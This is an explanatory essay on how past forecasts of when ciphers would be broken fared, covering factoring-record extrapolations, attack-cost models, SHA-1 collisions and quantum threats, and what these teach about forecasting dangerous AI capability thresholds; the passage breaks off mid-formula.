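# What the track record of cryptanalysis forecasts teaches about predicting dangerous AI capability thresholds

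## What was being predicted, and how a prediction can be scored

Cryptanalysis is the study of how to break ciphers, digital signatures and hash functions, the mathematical tools that protect bank logins, private messages and software updates. These tools become easier to break as computers get faster and mathematicians find better attacks. Replacing one across millions of machines is slow, so people who run secure systems need a rough estimate, years ahead, of when it will stop being secure. Cryptographers have published such estimates for about fifty years. Some extrapolated from past attacks, some compared the cost of an attack with an assumed budget, some polled experts, and some estimated how large a quantum computer would have to be to break a given tool. Governments also set official deadlines for retiring these tools. Many of the predicted dates have now passed, so we can compare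 them with what happened.

Companies that build advanced AI face a similar task with much less history to draw on. Certain abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, call for safeguards that take a long time to build and must be ready before the ability arrives, so someone has to forecast when that will be. How much can these forecasters learn from the record of cryptanalysis?

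Since December 2026, the expected lifetime of a cipher has depended partly on a forecast about AI. That month, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, a rival AI developer, reporting that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld the details. Three days earlier, the NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, and two other US government offices had announced that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The two companies still moved the replacement of their own cryptography forward from several years out to the first half of 2027. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, called it "both prudent and urgent" for cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections.

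### Keys, bits and factoring

A key is a secret number that locks and unlocks data. In the simplest arrangement, the sender and the receiver share one key. An attacker with no better method tries every possible value, which is called brute force. A key of 128 binary digits, or bits, has 2^128 possible values. A machine that tested a trillion of them per second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all.

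Cryptographers measure other schemes on the same scale. A scheme has a security level of n bits if the best known attack takes about 2^n steps, so each extra bit doubles the work. NIST's glossary qualifies the figure with "roughly", which is fair because a security level reflects the attacks published so far. A better attack lowers it even if the key stays the same.

Public-key cryptography uses pairs of keys, one public and one private, so that strangers can communicate securely without first sharing a secret. The best-known example is RSA, which Rivest, Shamir and Adleman invented in 1977. The owner of the keys multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, and publishes the product N along with a second number, e. Anyone can encrypt a message m, written as a number, by computing the remainder when m^e is divided by N. Decrypting it requires a private number d, which the owner can easily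 compute from p and q. Anyone else who factors N into p and q can compute d too. Factoring a small N such as 3,233 (53 × 61) is easy, but nobody has published a fast method for factoring an N of several hundred digits on ordinary computers, and nobody has proved that no such method exists.

Factoring does have shortcuts, though, and RSA keys must be long to make up for them. Barker and Barker (2025), in *Recommendation for Key Management*, a draft of NIST's guidance, equate a 2,048-bit RSA key with a security level of 112 bits, a 3,072-bit key with 128 bits and a 15,360-bit key with 256. The best shortcut known for ordinary computers is the number field sieve (NFS), whose running time grows faster than any fixed power of the key's length but more slowly than an exponential. Different ways of calculating the security level from that running time give different answers. *New RSA number factored*,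 a September 2026 post on the mathematician John D. Cook's site, gives 107 bits for RSA-2048, five fewer than the NIST draft, which is a 32-fold difference in the attacker's work.

Public contests provide hard evidence for scoring predictions. Since 1991 researchers have competed to factor a list of RSA challenge numbers, and the largest factored so far is the record. A French and American team used 2,700 core-years to factor an 829-bit number in 2020, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge*, a release from the University of California San Diego. Nadia Heninger, a member of the team, explained in the release that cryptographers need regular records to keep their key-size recommendations up to date. In September 2026, *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gave the factors of an 896-bit number, which were computed with Anthropic's model Claude. RSA-2048 is about 35 billion times harder to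 factor than RSA-896, according to an extrapolation in *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an unofficial monitoring site.

### Hash collisions

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. Signature software signs the fingerprint instead of the message. A collision is two different messages with the same fingerprint. If an attacker can find a collision between a harmless message and a harmful one, a signature on the harmless message is also valid for the harmful one.

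Collisions always exist because there are more messages than fingerprints, so security depends on how hard they are to find. For an n-bit fingerprint, the generic method takes about 2^(n/2) steps, for the same reason that a room of 23 people has an even chance of containing a shared birthday. SHA-1, a hash function designed in 1995 and the worldwide standard for nearly two decades, has 160-bit fingerprints, so finding a collision should have taken about 2^80 steps.

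A chosen-prefix collision is more dangerous than a plain collision, in which the attacker has little control over what the two messages contain. The attacker first chooses two different openings, then computes endings that make the fingerprints match. Leurent and Peyrin produced a chosen-prefix collision in *SHA-1 is a Shambles* and used it to build two identity certificates, one in a victim's name and one in an attacker's. A signature on the attacker's certificate was also valid for the false one in the victim's name.

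### What a quantum computer would change

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor described an algorithm that would factor large numbers quickly on a quantum computer. It turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor N = 15, for example, the algorithm can use the powers of 7. Their remainders after division by 15 are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the period is 4. Half the period is 2, and the second power of 7 has remainder 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For larger N, the two neighbours usually share a factor with N, and a quick classical calculation extracts it.

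With a 2,048-bit N, the period is so long that no published method can find it in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. A quantum computer can process a superposition of a vast number of powers and use interference between them to find the period. The number of steps grows only as a modest power of the key's length, so a longer RSA key would add little security. The same approach would also break elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main public-key family in use. Quantum computers would weaken hash functions and shared-key ciphers far less.

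Existing quantum computers are nowhere near large or reliable enough to break deployed RSA keys. *Is RSA broken?* lists 21 as the number factored with Shor's algorithm, and the post on Cook's site disputes even that, arguing that nobody has factored 21 on a quantum computer "without cheating". Forecasters call a machine that could break deployed public-key cryptography a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC), and often specify that it must break RSA-2048 within 24 hours. Cryptographers have designed replacement schemes, known as post-quantum cryptography, to resist such a machine.

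### Three meanings of "fallen"

People call a scheme broken on at least three different occasions:

- **Theoretical break:** someone publishes an attack that needs fewer steps than brute force, whether or not anyone could afford to run it.
- **Public demonstration:** someone runs an attack and publishes a result that others can check.
- **Affordable attack:** the cost drops within the budget of a particular adversary, who might be a student, a criminal group or a state.

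SHA-1 met all three definitions, years apart. In 2005 a team of researchers published a collision attack estimated to take 2^69 steps, about two thousand times fewer than the generic 2^80 but still far more than nearly anyone could run. The first actual collision came in February 2017. By January 2020 Leurent and Peyrin had reduced the price of a plain collision to about $11,000 and that of a chosen-prefix collision to about $45,000, which they described as within the means of academic researchers. They themselves paid $75,000 to rent 900 graphics cards for two months. A forecast that SHA-1 would "fall" in 2010 was five years late if scored against the published attack and seven years early if scored against the first collision.

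An attack can also become affordable to some adversaries before anyone publicly demonstrates it. Leurent and Peyrin judged that an earlier version of the chosen-prefix attack, which nobody had yet run, was already within practical reach of very well-funded organisations. Affordability also depends on equipment. *On the Cost of ASIC Hardware Crackers* studies what the SHA-1 attacks would cost on purpose-built chips.

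Even "theoretical break" needs a qualification. In November 2026 Anthropic shared a quantum algorithm against lattice problems, which underlie several of NIST's post-quantum standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that at the key sizes in the standards, the algorithm needs vastly more computation than known attacks. The advance is asymptotic, meaning that it appears only as keys grow very large. It changed what cryptographers believe about how fast security rises with key size.

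Outsiders cannot yet place the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December under any of the three headings. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that the NSA did not specify which systems they affect. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the network company Cloudflare, who was among those briefed and advised readers to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. A public record gives only the latest date by which an attack became possible, because somebody may have had it earlier and kept quiet.

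### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or government has said it will require stronger safeguards. In biology, it might be the point at which a model gives someone with ordinary scientific training enough help to make and spread a known pathogen, when they would have failed without the model. In cybersecurity, it might be the point at which a model can find an unknown flaw in well-defended software and exploit it without human guidance.

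The three meanings of "fallen" have rough counterparts for AI capabilities. A capability may exist in an unreleased model, as in the December disclosure. Someone may demonstrate it publicly. Or people who intend harm may be able to obtain and afford it. A forecast of "dangerous AI by 2028" could refer to any of these.

AI forecasts are harder to settle, however. Anyone with a computer can multiply Weis's two primes and confirm that the product is RSA-896. No comparable check exists for "enough help", which depends on who receives the help, what they could have done alone and how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. Two careful evaluators could disagree about whether a threshold had been crossed, and so about how far off the forecast was.

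### Scoring a forecast

The simplest measure is the number of years between the predicted date and the actual one. Calculating it means deciding what the forecaster meant by "fallen". If the event has not happened yet, we can calculate only a minimum error. For example, someone who predicted a public factorisation of RSA-2048 by 2020 was off by at least six years as of December 2026.

A forecast's score should also reflect the direction of its error. A forecast is too early if the scheme outlives the predicted date, and too late if the attack arrives first. Errors of the same size have very different consequences in the two directions, because a forecast that is too late leaves people exposed. According to the press report in ComplexDiscovery's *SHA-1 Collision Attacks are Now Actually Practical and a Looming Danger*, the 2017 collision came three years sooner than cryptographers had expected,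 so their forecast was three years too late. The collision also cost far less than they had expected, at $110,000.

When a forecaster states a probability, a single outcome doesn't show much about how good the forecast was. A person who gave a 20% chance to an event that later occurred may have judged the evidence well. The usual test is calibration, which means that about one in five of the events a forecaster gives a 20% chance should happen. Cryptanalysis offers few such forecasts, and many of them concern the same handful of schemes, so often the best available test is whether the probability was reasonable given what people knew at the time.

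The last criterion is whether the forecast protected those who acted on it. A forecast can do well on this criterion even when it is wrong by many years, because defenders usually leave a safety margin by retiring a defence before they expect it to fail. NIST barred SHA-1 for digital signatures at the end of 2013. An organisation that complied had stopped signing with it three years before the first collision, even though cryptographers in general had misjudged when that collision would come. Others concluded from the same evidence that they could wait. *The First Collision for Full SHA-1* attributes much of industry's reluctance to move away from SHA-1 to the belief that an actual collision was impractical.

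Encryption needs a wider margin than signatures because an attacker can copy encrypted data today and read it once an attack exists. This is commonly called "harvest now, decrypt later", and the NSA warned in its advisory that adversaries are already doing it. In Barker and Barker's example, an algorithm's secure life ends in December 2050 and the data must stay secret for ten years, so nobody should encrypt that data with the algorithm after December 2040.

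The arithmetic shows how much error a margin can absorb. Let P be the predicted year of failure, F the actual year, m the margin and L the number of years the data must stay secret. Users stop encrypting in year P − m, so their last data must hold until P − m + L. They are safe if that year is no later than F, which is the same as

P − F ≤ m − L.

The left side is how late the forecast was. If the margin is twelve years and the data must stay secret for five, the forecast can be seven years late without harm to the users. The same users would lose some of their secrets with a margin of three years, even if the forecast were perfect.

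Readers can seldom tell how much of the date in a published recommendation is prediction and how much is safety margin. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry, 2020) compares several recommendations, and for 2026 the minimum RSA key ranges from 1,569 bits under one academic formula to 3,072 bits under European and US government-backed guidance. This gap may reflect disagreement about how fast attacks will improve, or only about how much margin to add.

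Protection is also the easiest of the four criteria to game. A forecaster who announces every year that all ciphers will fall next year will never leave a follower exposed. But followers would have to keep changing ciphers, a process Barker and Barker describe as costly, slow and disruptive, and they may stop listening after a few false alarms. A good score for protection counts for more when the error in years was small, or when the forecaster stated the margin openly.

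## Extrapolating the series of factoring records

The simplest way to predict when a key length will be broken is to plot past records against their dates and extend the curve. Factoring suits this method because its records go back more than thirty years and are easy to check. Richard Brent, a mathematician then at Oxford, extended the curve in 2000, and most of the dates his formula gives have now passed.

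### The records

The table covers records set with general-purpose methods, which work on any number, not only those of a special form. Most of the dates up to 2020 come from mathematician Paul Zimmermann's list, *Integer Factoring Records*.

| Number | Digits | Bits | Date factored | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-129 | 129 | 426 | April 1994 | 5,000 MIPS-years |
| RSA-155 | 155 | 512 | 22 August 1999 | 8,000 MIPS-years |
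| RSA-200 | 200 | 663 | 9 May 2005 | about 75 core-years (2.2 GHz Opteron) |
| RSA-768 | 232 | 768 | 12 December 2009 | almost 2,000 core-years (2.2 GHz Opteron) |
| RSA-240 | 240 | 795 | 2 December 2019 | 900 core-years (2.1 GHz Xeon) |
| RSA-250 | 250 | 829 | 28 February 2020 | 2,700 core-years (2.1 GHz Xeon) |
| RSA-260 | 260 | 862 | 3 September 2026 | 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 270 | 896 | 19 September 2026 | about 30 GPU-years |

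RSA Laboratories, which ran the challenge, first named the numbers by their length in decimal digits and later by their length in bits, so RSA-240 is larger than RSA-768.

The units of effort changed along with the computers. A MIPS-year is the work a machine does in a year at a million instructions per second. *Recent Progress and Prospects for Integer Factorisation Algorithms* (Brent, 2000) called this measure convenient but not to be "taken too seriously". A core-year is a year's work by one processor core, and a GPU-year is a year's work by one graphics card, which has thousands of small cores. Only entries with the same unit and chip can be compared directly.

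The table omits RSA-270 because factoring it did not set a record: it has 270 digits, as RSA-896 does, but is one bit shorter. Eric Lu, the engineer who factored RSA-260, factored RSA-270 on 12 November 2026, and *Is RSA broken?* lists the product of the two published factors as verified.

### Where the cube root comes from

To predict the next record, Brent needed to know how the work of factoring a number grows with its length, which depends on the algorithm. A team used the quadratic sieve to factor RSA-129 far sooner than the inventors of RSA had predicted in 1977. Every later record in the table came from the number field sieve. Both methods search for two numbers, x and y, whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N, the number being factored. Then N divides (x − y)(x + y), and x − y often shares a prime factor with N.

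A small example is N = 1,649. When divided by N, the square of 41 leaves a remainder of 32, and the square of 43 leaves 200. Neither remainder is a perfect square, but their product is 6,400, which is 80². The product of 41 and 43 leaves a remainder of 114, so 114² and 80² leave the same remainder. The difference between 114 and 80 is 34, which shares the factor 17 with 1,649. Dividing 1,649 by 17 gives the other factor, 97.

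The remainders 32 and 200 were useful because they have no prime factors except 2 and 5, which made it easy to combine them into a square. To factor a number of several hundred digits, computers have to search an enormous set of candidates for ones whose prime factors are all fairly small. This stage, called sieving, splits easily among thousands of machines. A second stage solves a huge system of linear equations to find a combination whose product is a square. The number field sieve uses more advanced algebra to make the candidates much smaller, so more of them have only small prime factors.

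Brent gave the running time of the number field sieve as

exp(c (ln N)^(1/3) (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

where c is a constant. The logarithm of the running time is the expression inside the outer brackets. For a number with D digits, ln N is about 2.3 × D, so the first factor grows with the cube root of D. The second factor grows much more slowly. It rises by about 8% between 155 and 309 digits, while the cube root rises by 26%, and Brent treated it as constant.

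Brent also relied on Moore's law, which he stated as a doubling of circuit density every 18 months or so. If computing power doubles at regular intervals, its logarithm rises in a straight line over time. The largest number that can be factored is the one that takes all the available computing power, so the cube root of D should also rise in a straight line. Brent applied the same reasoning to the elliptic curve method, another factoring algorithm. Its running time contains a square root where the sieve's has a cube root, so he plotted the square root of the record's number of digits.

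The line that Brent fitted to the factoring records was

Y = 13.24 D^(1/3) + 1928.6,

where Y is the year in which someone would factor a general number of D digits.

### How the forecast did

For RSA-768, which has 232 digits, the cube root is 6.145. Multiplying by 13.24 gives 81.4, and adding 1928.6 gives the very end of 2009. The number was actually factored on 12 December 2009. The method isn't precise enough to expect such a close match, but this was a genuine forecast, made more than nine years ahead. The formula was much less accurate after that.

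| Digits | Year from the formula | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2006.0 | May 2005 | 8 months too late |
| 232 | 2010.0 | December 2009 | none |
| 240 | 2010.9 | December 2019 | 9 years too early |
| 250 | 2012.0 | February 2020 | 8 years too early |
| 260 | 2013.1 | September 2026 | nearly 14 years too early |
| 270 | 2014.2 | September 2026 | more than 12 years too early |
| 309 | 2018.1 | not factored by 1 December 2026 | at least 8 years too early |

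The last row gives the length of a 1,024-bit key, which much of the internet still used when Brent was writing. *Is RSA broken?* listed RSA-1024 as unfactored on 1 December 2026 and estimated that factoring it would take about 30 times as much work as factoring RSA-896.

For its first decade the forecast looked excellent. *Architecture of a Quantum Multicomputer Optimized for Shor's Factoring Algorithm*, a 2006 thesis, cited an estimate from 2000 with the same two dates, 2010 for a 768-bit key and 2018 for a 1,024-bit key, and judged that progress "appears to be on track". By the end of 2009, after nine accurate years, there was even more reason to trust the forecast, but it would turn out to be wrong by nearly nine years.

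Brent's line at least erred in the safer direction. An organisation that followed it and stopped using 1,024-bit keys by 2018 replaced them sooner than the public record required. The team that factored RSA-768 was even more cautious and advised phasing those keys out within three or four years.

The slope of the line was part of the problem. Brent took the curve's shape from Moore's law but its slope from past records, and that slope was steeper than Moore's law alone could sustain. By the sieve's running-time formula, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about seven million times as much work as factoring a 512-bit one. To go from 512 to 1,024 bits between 1999 and 2018, record-setters would have had to double their effective computing power about every ten months. Doubling every 18 months would have given them a factor of about 5,000, so better algorithms and larger projects would have had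 to supply a further factor of more than a thousand.

Factoring algorithms improved rapidly in the 1990s. RSA-129 took about 5,000 MIPS-years with the quadratic sieve, and two years later RSA-130, a slightly larger number, took only 1,000 with the number field sieve. Choosing the number field sieve's polynomials better then reduced the work by another factor of more than ten for numbers of 140 to 155 digits. Katja Grace's 2013 study *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, which included factoring, found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Extrapolating a line fitted to such a period projects its algorithmic progress forward along with Moore's law, whether or not the forecaster expects that progress to continue. After listing the effort behind three recent factorisations, Brent warned that "extrapolation of these figures is risky" because the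 later ones had used better algorithms and it was unclear how much more the algorithms could improve.

### Why the curve flattened after 2009

By the running-time formula, the work needed to factor the record number grew about 6,000-fold in the ten years from RSA-155 to RSA-768, but only about sixfold in the ten years from RSA-768 to RSA-250. People have offered several explanations for the slowdown, which can be tested against the effort figures.

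After RSA-768, record-setters stopped increasing the amount of computer time they used. The efforts for RSA-200 and RSA-768 are both given in core-years on a 2.2 GHz Opteron, so they can be compared directly. RSA-768 took about 27 times as many core-years as RSA-200, and was about 28 times harder according to the running-time formula. These rough figures suggest that the whole advance between 2005 and 2009 came from using more computer time, with little help from faster chips or better algorithms. Brent's forecast for 232 digits came true because a group of researchers was willing to keep many hundreds of machines sieving for almost two years. The 2006 thesis had described moderately large jumps in the record as "primarily a matter of commitment of resources". Ten years after RSA-768, the RSA-240 team used 900 core-years, less than half as many as the RSA-768 team, though on somewhat faster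 cores.

Fewer prizes may have contributed, but they can't explain much. RSA Laboratories ended its challenge in 2007 and withdrew the remaining awards, saying that the industry now understood the strength of common algorithms much better. According to Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored*, the RSA-768 result came too late for its $50,000 prize. The team had continued without it. After 2009, people also kept factoring challenge numbers smaller than RSA-768, including RSA-704 in 2012, RSA-220 in 2016 and RSA-230 in 2018. Plenty of people could run the software, but few were prepared to run it at record scale. The same six researchers set the next two records, in 2019 and 2020, and three of them had worked on RSA-768.

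Slower progress in hardware explains more. The RSA-240 team estimated that better hardware had made its computation only 1.25 to 1.67 times faster than it would have been on the computers used for RSA-768. Doubling every 18 months would have made it about a hundred times faster over the same decade. The estimate is per core, however, and chips had many more cores by 2019, so the same money bought more sieving than the estimate suggests.

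Much of the growth in computing power was also in graphics cards, which the factoring software hardly used. *Cofactorization on Graphics Processing Units*, written while RSA-768 was the record, moved one step of the number field sieve onto a graphics card. That step checks whether what remains of a candidate after sieving splits into acceptable primes. The sieving itself needs a lot of memory and stayed on ordinary processors.

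The lack of a better algorithm is the weakest of the explanations. Nobody published one, and *Smooth Subsum Search* (2023) attributed new records mostly to better implementations and hardware, and found little progress in new techniques for practical factoring. But the number field sieve, already in use for RSA-130 in 1996, carried the record to 768 bits on Brent's schedule. Improvements within the algorithm also continued. The RSA-240 team credited them with a speed-up of three to four times over RSA-768, more than it credited to hardware.

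The most recent theoretical advance has not changed this. In November 2026 Google published papers proving the running time of the number field sieve without the unproven assumptions that Brent and everyone else had relied on. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) reports that Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, pointed out that the proof does not make the sieve faster.

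### The jump of September 2026

On 3 September 2026 Lu, who works at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit factor of RSA-260 on X. Press coverage the next day suggested that he had done it without AI, but the technical account he published on 9 September differed. kjfriedo's Slovak-language summary of that account, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* ("RSA-260 has been factored; GPUs and AI agents helped achieve the new record"), reports that Lu used the number field sieve and a heavily optimised version of CADO-NFS, the open-source software that the French and American team had used for RSA-250. His main change was to move the sieving and the linear algebra onto graphics cards.

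Several copies of Devin, Cognition's AI coding agent, helped to write and optimise the code for the graphics cards, tune the parameters and organise the runs. Lu stressed that he had not found a new mathematical attack on RSA.

The computation took about 4,900 GPU-days: 643 for choosing the polynomial, 3,813 for sieving and 467 for linear algebra. Sieving produced 13.85 billion relations (the usable candidates from which the square is built), and 8.3 billion of them were distinct. The system of equations had about 656 million rows, roughly a hundred times as many as the one for RSA-155. Lu estimated the cost at about $414,000 at market prices, although he ran the job on spare capacity in Cognition's clusters. He also estimated that sieving cost about a tenth as much as with the best publicly known methods. The main computation took about two weeks, compared with a few months for RSA-250.

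The balance between the stages changed surprisingly little. *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) reports that sieving took 2,450 of the 2,700 core-years for RSA-250 and linear algebra took 250. Linear algebra was again about a tenth of the total for RSA-260. In 2000 Brent had called this stage the main obstacle to running the number field sieve on many machines at once, because the machines have to exchange so much data. If Lu had moved only the sieving to graphics cards, linear algebra would have become a serious bottleneck.

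Sixteen days later Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, broke the record again with RSA-896. *Is RSA broken?* reports that the computation took about 30 GPU-years over ten days, on up to 2,048 graphics cards. Weis had also adapted CADO-NFS to graphics cards with Claude's help and used idle machines. At Lu's price per GPU-day, the computation would have cost about $900,000.

It is unknown how much of this was due to AI, because nobody has measured how long the programming would have taken without it. Both men had AI agents helping with the code, and they produced working versions of a difficult program within weeks of each other, after years in which nobody had published one good enough to break the record. But both also worked at AI companies with large clusters of idle graphics cards, which most number theorists don't have. Others were working on graphics cards too. *cuda-mpqs*, a project hosted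 at Paderborn University, ran an entire quadratic sieve on them and factored RSA-155 in July 2026. The agents probably reduced the programming work enough for one engineer to attempt it, and the clusters provided the computing power to run the program.

The jump also confirms that the flat years did not reflect a limit of the algorithm. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped factor RSA-250, said in *What's the tech behind the record-breaking RSA-260 crack?* (Hall, 2026) that RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much computation as RSA-250 and was "certainly feasible". That would have been about 8,000 core-years on 2020 processors, four times the nominal effort of a project that academics completed in 2009, so a determined group could have factored RSA-260 years earlier.

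Correcting Brent's error by fitting a new line to recent records would have produced an error in the opposite direction. A forecaster who did this in 2020, again using the cube root and drawing the line through RSA-768 and RSA-250, would have predicted a 270-digit factorisation in about 2031, more than four years too late. For 309 digits, the new line would have given about 2050, where Brent's gave 2018. Both forecasts use the same algorithm and the same formula for its running time. They differ by 32 years because Brent's assumes that people will keep increasing their efforts as they did before 2000, while the later one assumes the pattern of 2009 to 2020.

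### What a series of records leaves out

A factoring record proves that at least one group could factor a number of that size by that date. It does not prove that a larger number could not be factored, because the record also depends on whether anyone thought the next number worth the expense. Graphics cards improved every year from March 2020 to August 2026, which lowered the cost of an attack for anyone prepared to write the software. The record did not change in that time, so a chart of records would have shown no progress.

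The series also covers only one way to attack RSA, so a forecaster watching it alone would have missed an attack that forges signatures without factoring the key. Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "RSA"*, describes researchers who did this for a 1,024-bit key, well beyond the factoring record, in 1,380 core-years, about half the nominal effort for RSA-250. The attack works only on signatures without the formatting that real systems normally add, and it doesn't reveal the private key, so it threatens few users. The underlying research dates from 2007, but nearly two decades passed before anyone carried out the attack publicly.

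Public factoring records also omit secret work, so they cannot confirm or rule out a rumoured breakthrough. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who used to work for OpenAI, said in November 2026 that leading AI companies may hold unpublished results that affect current cryptographic standards. But he rejected the rumour that one of them had a practical method for factoring large numbers quickly, according to EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026).

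In a 1995 forecast, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko allowed for secrecy by estimating separately how much computing power an open project and a covert attacker could assemble. He gave the open project more because it could recruit volunteers over the internet. That was sensible a year after some 600 volunteers had helped factor RSA-129, since an attacker could hardly ask strangers for help and keep the work secret. The assumption is much weaker now. RSA-260 and RSA-896 each took one engineer, some AI agents and one company's spare computing capacity to factor, and if Lu and Weis had said nothing, few people outside their companies would have known.

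## Cost models of an attack

A cost model can predict when a key will become affordable to break even if nobody has tried to break one like it. The forecaster counts the steps in the best known attack, prices the computing those steps need, projects that price forward and finds the year when it falls within an attacker's budget. This avoids the main weakness of a series of records, which stops advancing whenever people lose interest in setting new ones. But the forecaster has to make an assumption at every stage, and an error in any of them can move the date by years.

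### Pricing a factorisation

For RSA, the number of steps comes from the running time of the number field sieve. Brent left one constant in the running time as c. With its value filled in, factoring a number n takes time proportional to

exp(1.923 (ln n)^(1/3) (ln ln n)^(2/3)).

Because the time is only proportional to this expression, the formula gives only the relative time needed to factor two numbers. To estimate a price, a forecaster has to start from a factorisation whose cost is known. The best-documented recent one is RSA-260, an 862-bit number, which cost about $414,000 to factor.

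| | 862 bits | 1,024 bits |
|---|---|---|
| ln n | 597.5 | 709.8 |
| (ln n)^(1/3) | 8.42 | 8.92 |
| (ln ln n)^(2/3) | 3.44 | 3.51 |
| Whole exponent | 55.79 | 60.14 |

The exponents differ by 4.35, and e^4.35 is about 77. Factoring a 1,024-bit key should therefore cost about 77 times as much as factoring RSA-260, or roughly $32 million. It would take about 1,000 GPU-years, or about six months on a cluster of 2,048 graphics cards, the most that Weis used for RSA-896.

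The next step is to project the price. If the price of computing halves every 18 months, the $32 million falls to $1 million in early 2034. If it halves every three years, that takes until 2041. A large intelligence agency could afford $32 million today, but that is far more than a university research group could spend.

The formula works well between keys of similar size. It predicts that RSA-896 should take 2.6 times as much work as RSA-260, and they took about 30 and 13.5 GPU-years, a ratio of 2.2, although the GPU models may have differed. Scaling up from the 2,700 core-years spent on RSA-250 gives about 540,000 core-years for a 1,024-bit key. *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (Jacobs, 2026) reports an estimate of between 500,000 and 1 million.

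Estimates for much longer keys are less certain, because the full formula has 1.923 + o(1) where the version above has 1.923. The o(1) is a correction that shrinks towards zero as n grows, and nobody knows its exact size for keys of practical length. Most of it should cancel when comparing 862 bits with 1,024, but it may not when comparing 862 with 2,048. The simplified formula makes RSA-2048 about 90 billion times as hard to factor as RSA-260, while *New RSA number factored* gives 2^34, or about 17 billion. At Lu's prices, factoring RSA-2048 would cost $37 quadrillion by the first figure and $7 quadrillion by the second. Both are many times the world's annual output, so the difference doesn't matter in practice yet.

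The formula also leaves out the cost of memory. The system of equations for RSA-260 had 98.4 billion nonzero entries, according to kjfriedo, and storing their positions at four bytes each would take about 400 gigabytes. In theory the number of equations grows with the square root of the total work, so a 1,024-bit key would need about nine times as many, spread over machines that must constantly exchange data. *Batch NFS* (Bernstein and Lange, 2014) counted the area of the hardware as well as the running time, which raised the constant for a single key from 1.923 to 1.976. In the worked example, that change raises the price from $32 million to about $36 million. The result describes growth for very large keys, so the increase is only an indication of how much leaving out memory might matter.

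Google's November 2026 proof of the sieve's running time did not change these estimates, because cryptographers were already using that running time. The best bound proved before then, in 1992, was weaker, with a square root in place of the cube root (Faisal, 2026, *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*).

### Lenstra and Verheul's key sizes

The most influential cost model of this kind comes from Lenstra and Verheul's 2001 paper *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*. They complained that it was hard to tell what most key-size recommendations were based on. They wrote down every assumption as a number that readers could change, then calculated key sizes mechanically for designers planning 20 to 30 years ahead.

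Lenstra and Verheul first defined adequate security in terms of DES, the US government's Data Encryption Standard of 1977. DES has a 56-bit key, and no published attack is substantially faster in practice than trying all the keys. By default, they assumed that DES had been good enough for commercial use in 1982. Breaking it takes about 500,000 MIPS-years, so they treated that as more computation than an attacker could carry out in 1982.

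The other settings determine how fast this protection weakens. Computing power per dollar is set to double every 18 months, and an attacker's budget every ten years. Together these multiply the computation an attacker can afford by about 41,000 between 1982 and 2002, to some 20 billion MIPS-years. For RSA, better factoring methods are also set to halve the work of an attack every 18 months.

To convert effort into key length, the model starts from the 512-bit number factored in 1999, which took roughly 10,000 MIPS-years. Better methods would reduce that work fourfold by 2002. An adequate key in 2002 therefore had to be about 8 million times as hard to factor as the 512-bit number. The sieve formula gives a length of 1,028 bits for such a key, and the same calculation for 2026 gives 2,236 bits.

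The second figure depends heavily on the assumption that factoring methods keep improving. If they had stopped improving in 1999 and everything else had followed the model, about 1,530 bits would be enough for 2026. So the forecast adds roughly 700 bits for mathematical and programming progress that nobody could observe in advance.

Nobody has publicly factored a 1,024-bit key, but that does not by itself prove Lenstra and Verheul wrong. They wrote that they did "not aim to predict the future". They meant their key sizes as lower bounds for safe keys and deliberately underestimated the work an attacker would need. They also assumed that unpublished attacks were many years ahead of published ones, so they refused to infer safety from the public record.

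DES is a fairer comparison. It was adequate in 1982 by their definition, and volunteers publicly found a DES key 15 years later, in 1997. If 1,028-bit RSA was as strong in 2002 as DES had been in 1982, someone should have publicly factored a key of about that size around 2017. Nobody had by December 2026, so on this reading the model's prediction was at least nine years too early. Brent's error was about the same, although he extrapolated the record and the model did not.

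The individual settings can also be compared with what the RSA-240 team reported about the decade after RSA-768.

| Assumption | Expected change in ten years | Reported change, 2009 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 100 times | 1.25 to 1.67 times per core |
| Attacker's budget | 2 times | Record-setters used less than half as many core-years |
| Efficiency of factoring methods | 100 times | 3 to 4 times |

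The hardware row exaggerates the shortfall because its figure is per core and leaves out graphics cards. The budget row covers academic spending, which is a poor guide to an intelligence agency's. The shortfall in factoring methods is the hardest to explain away. Lenstra and Verheul, like Brent, had extrapolated from the rapid progress of the 1990s.

In 2004, Lenstra revised the model in *Key Lengths* to measure the cost of an attack in dollardays, the price of the equipment multiplied by the number of days it runs. He and Verheul had previously counted computations instead of dollars because they thought prices depended on subjective choices that changed over time. Under the new measure, an attack that needs a $40 million machine for one day and an attack that needs a $1 million machine for 40 days both cost 40 million dollardays. Lenstra estimated that breaking DES in 1982 would have cost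 that much, and he considered a system adequately protected as long as an attack on it cost more.

The revision kept the 18-month halving of costs but let the attacker's budget stay constant. The security level needed in year y became

56 + 2(y − 1982)/3,

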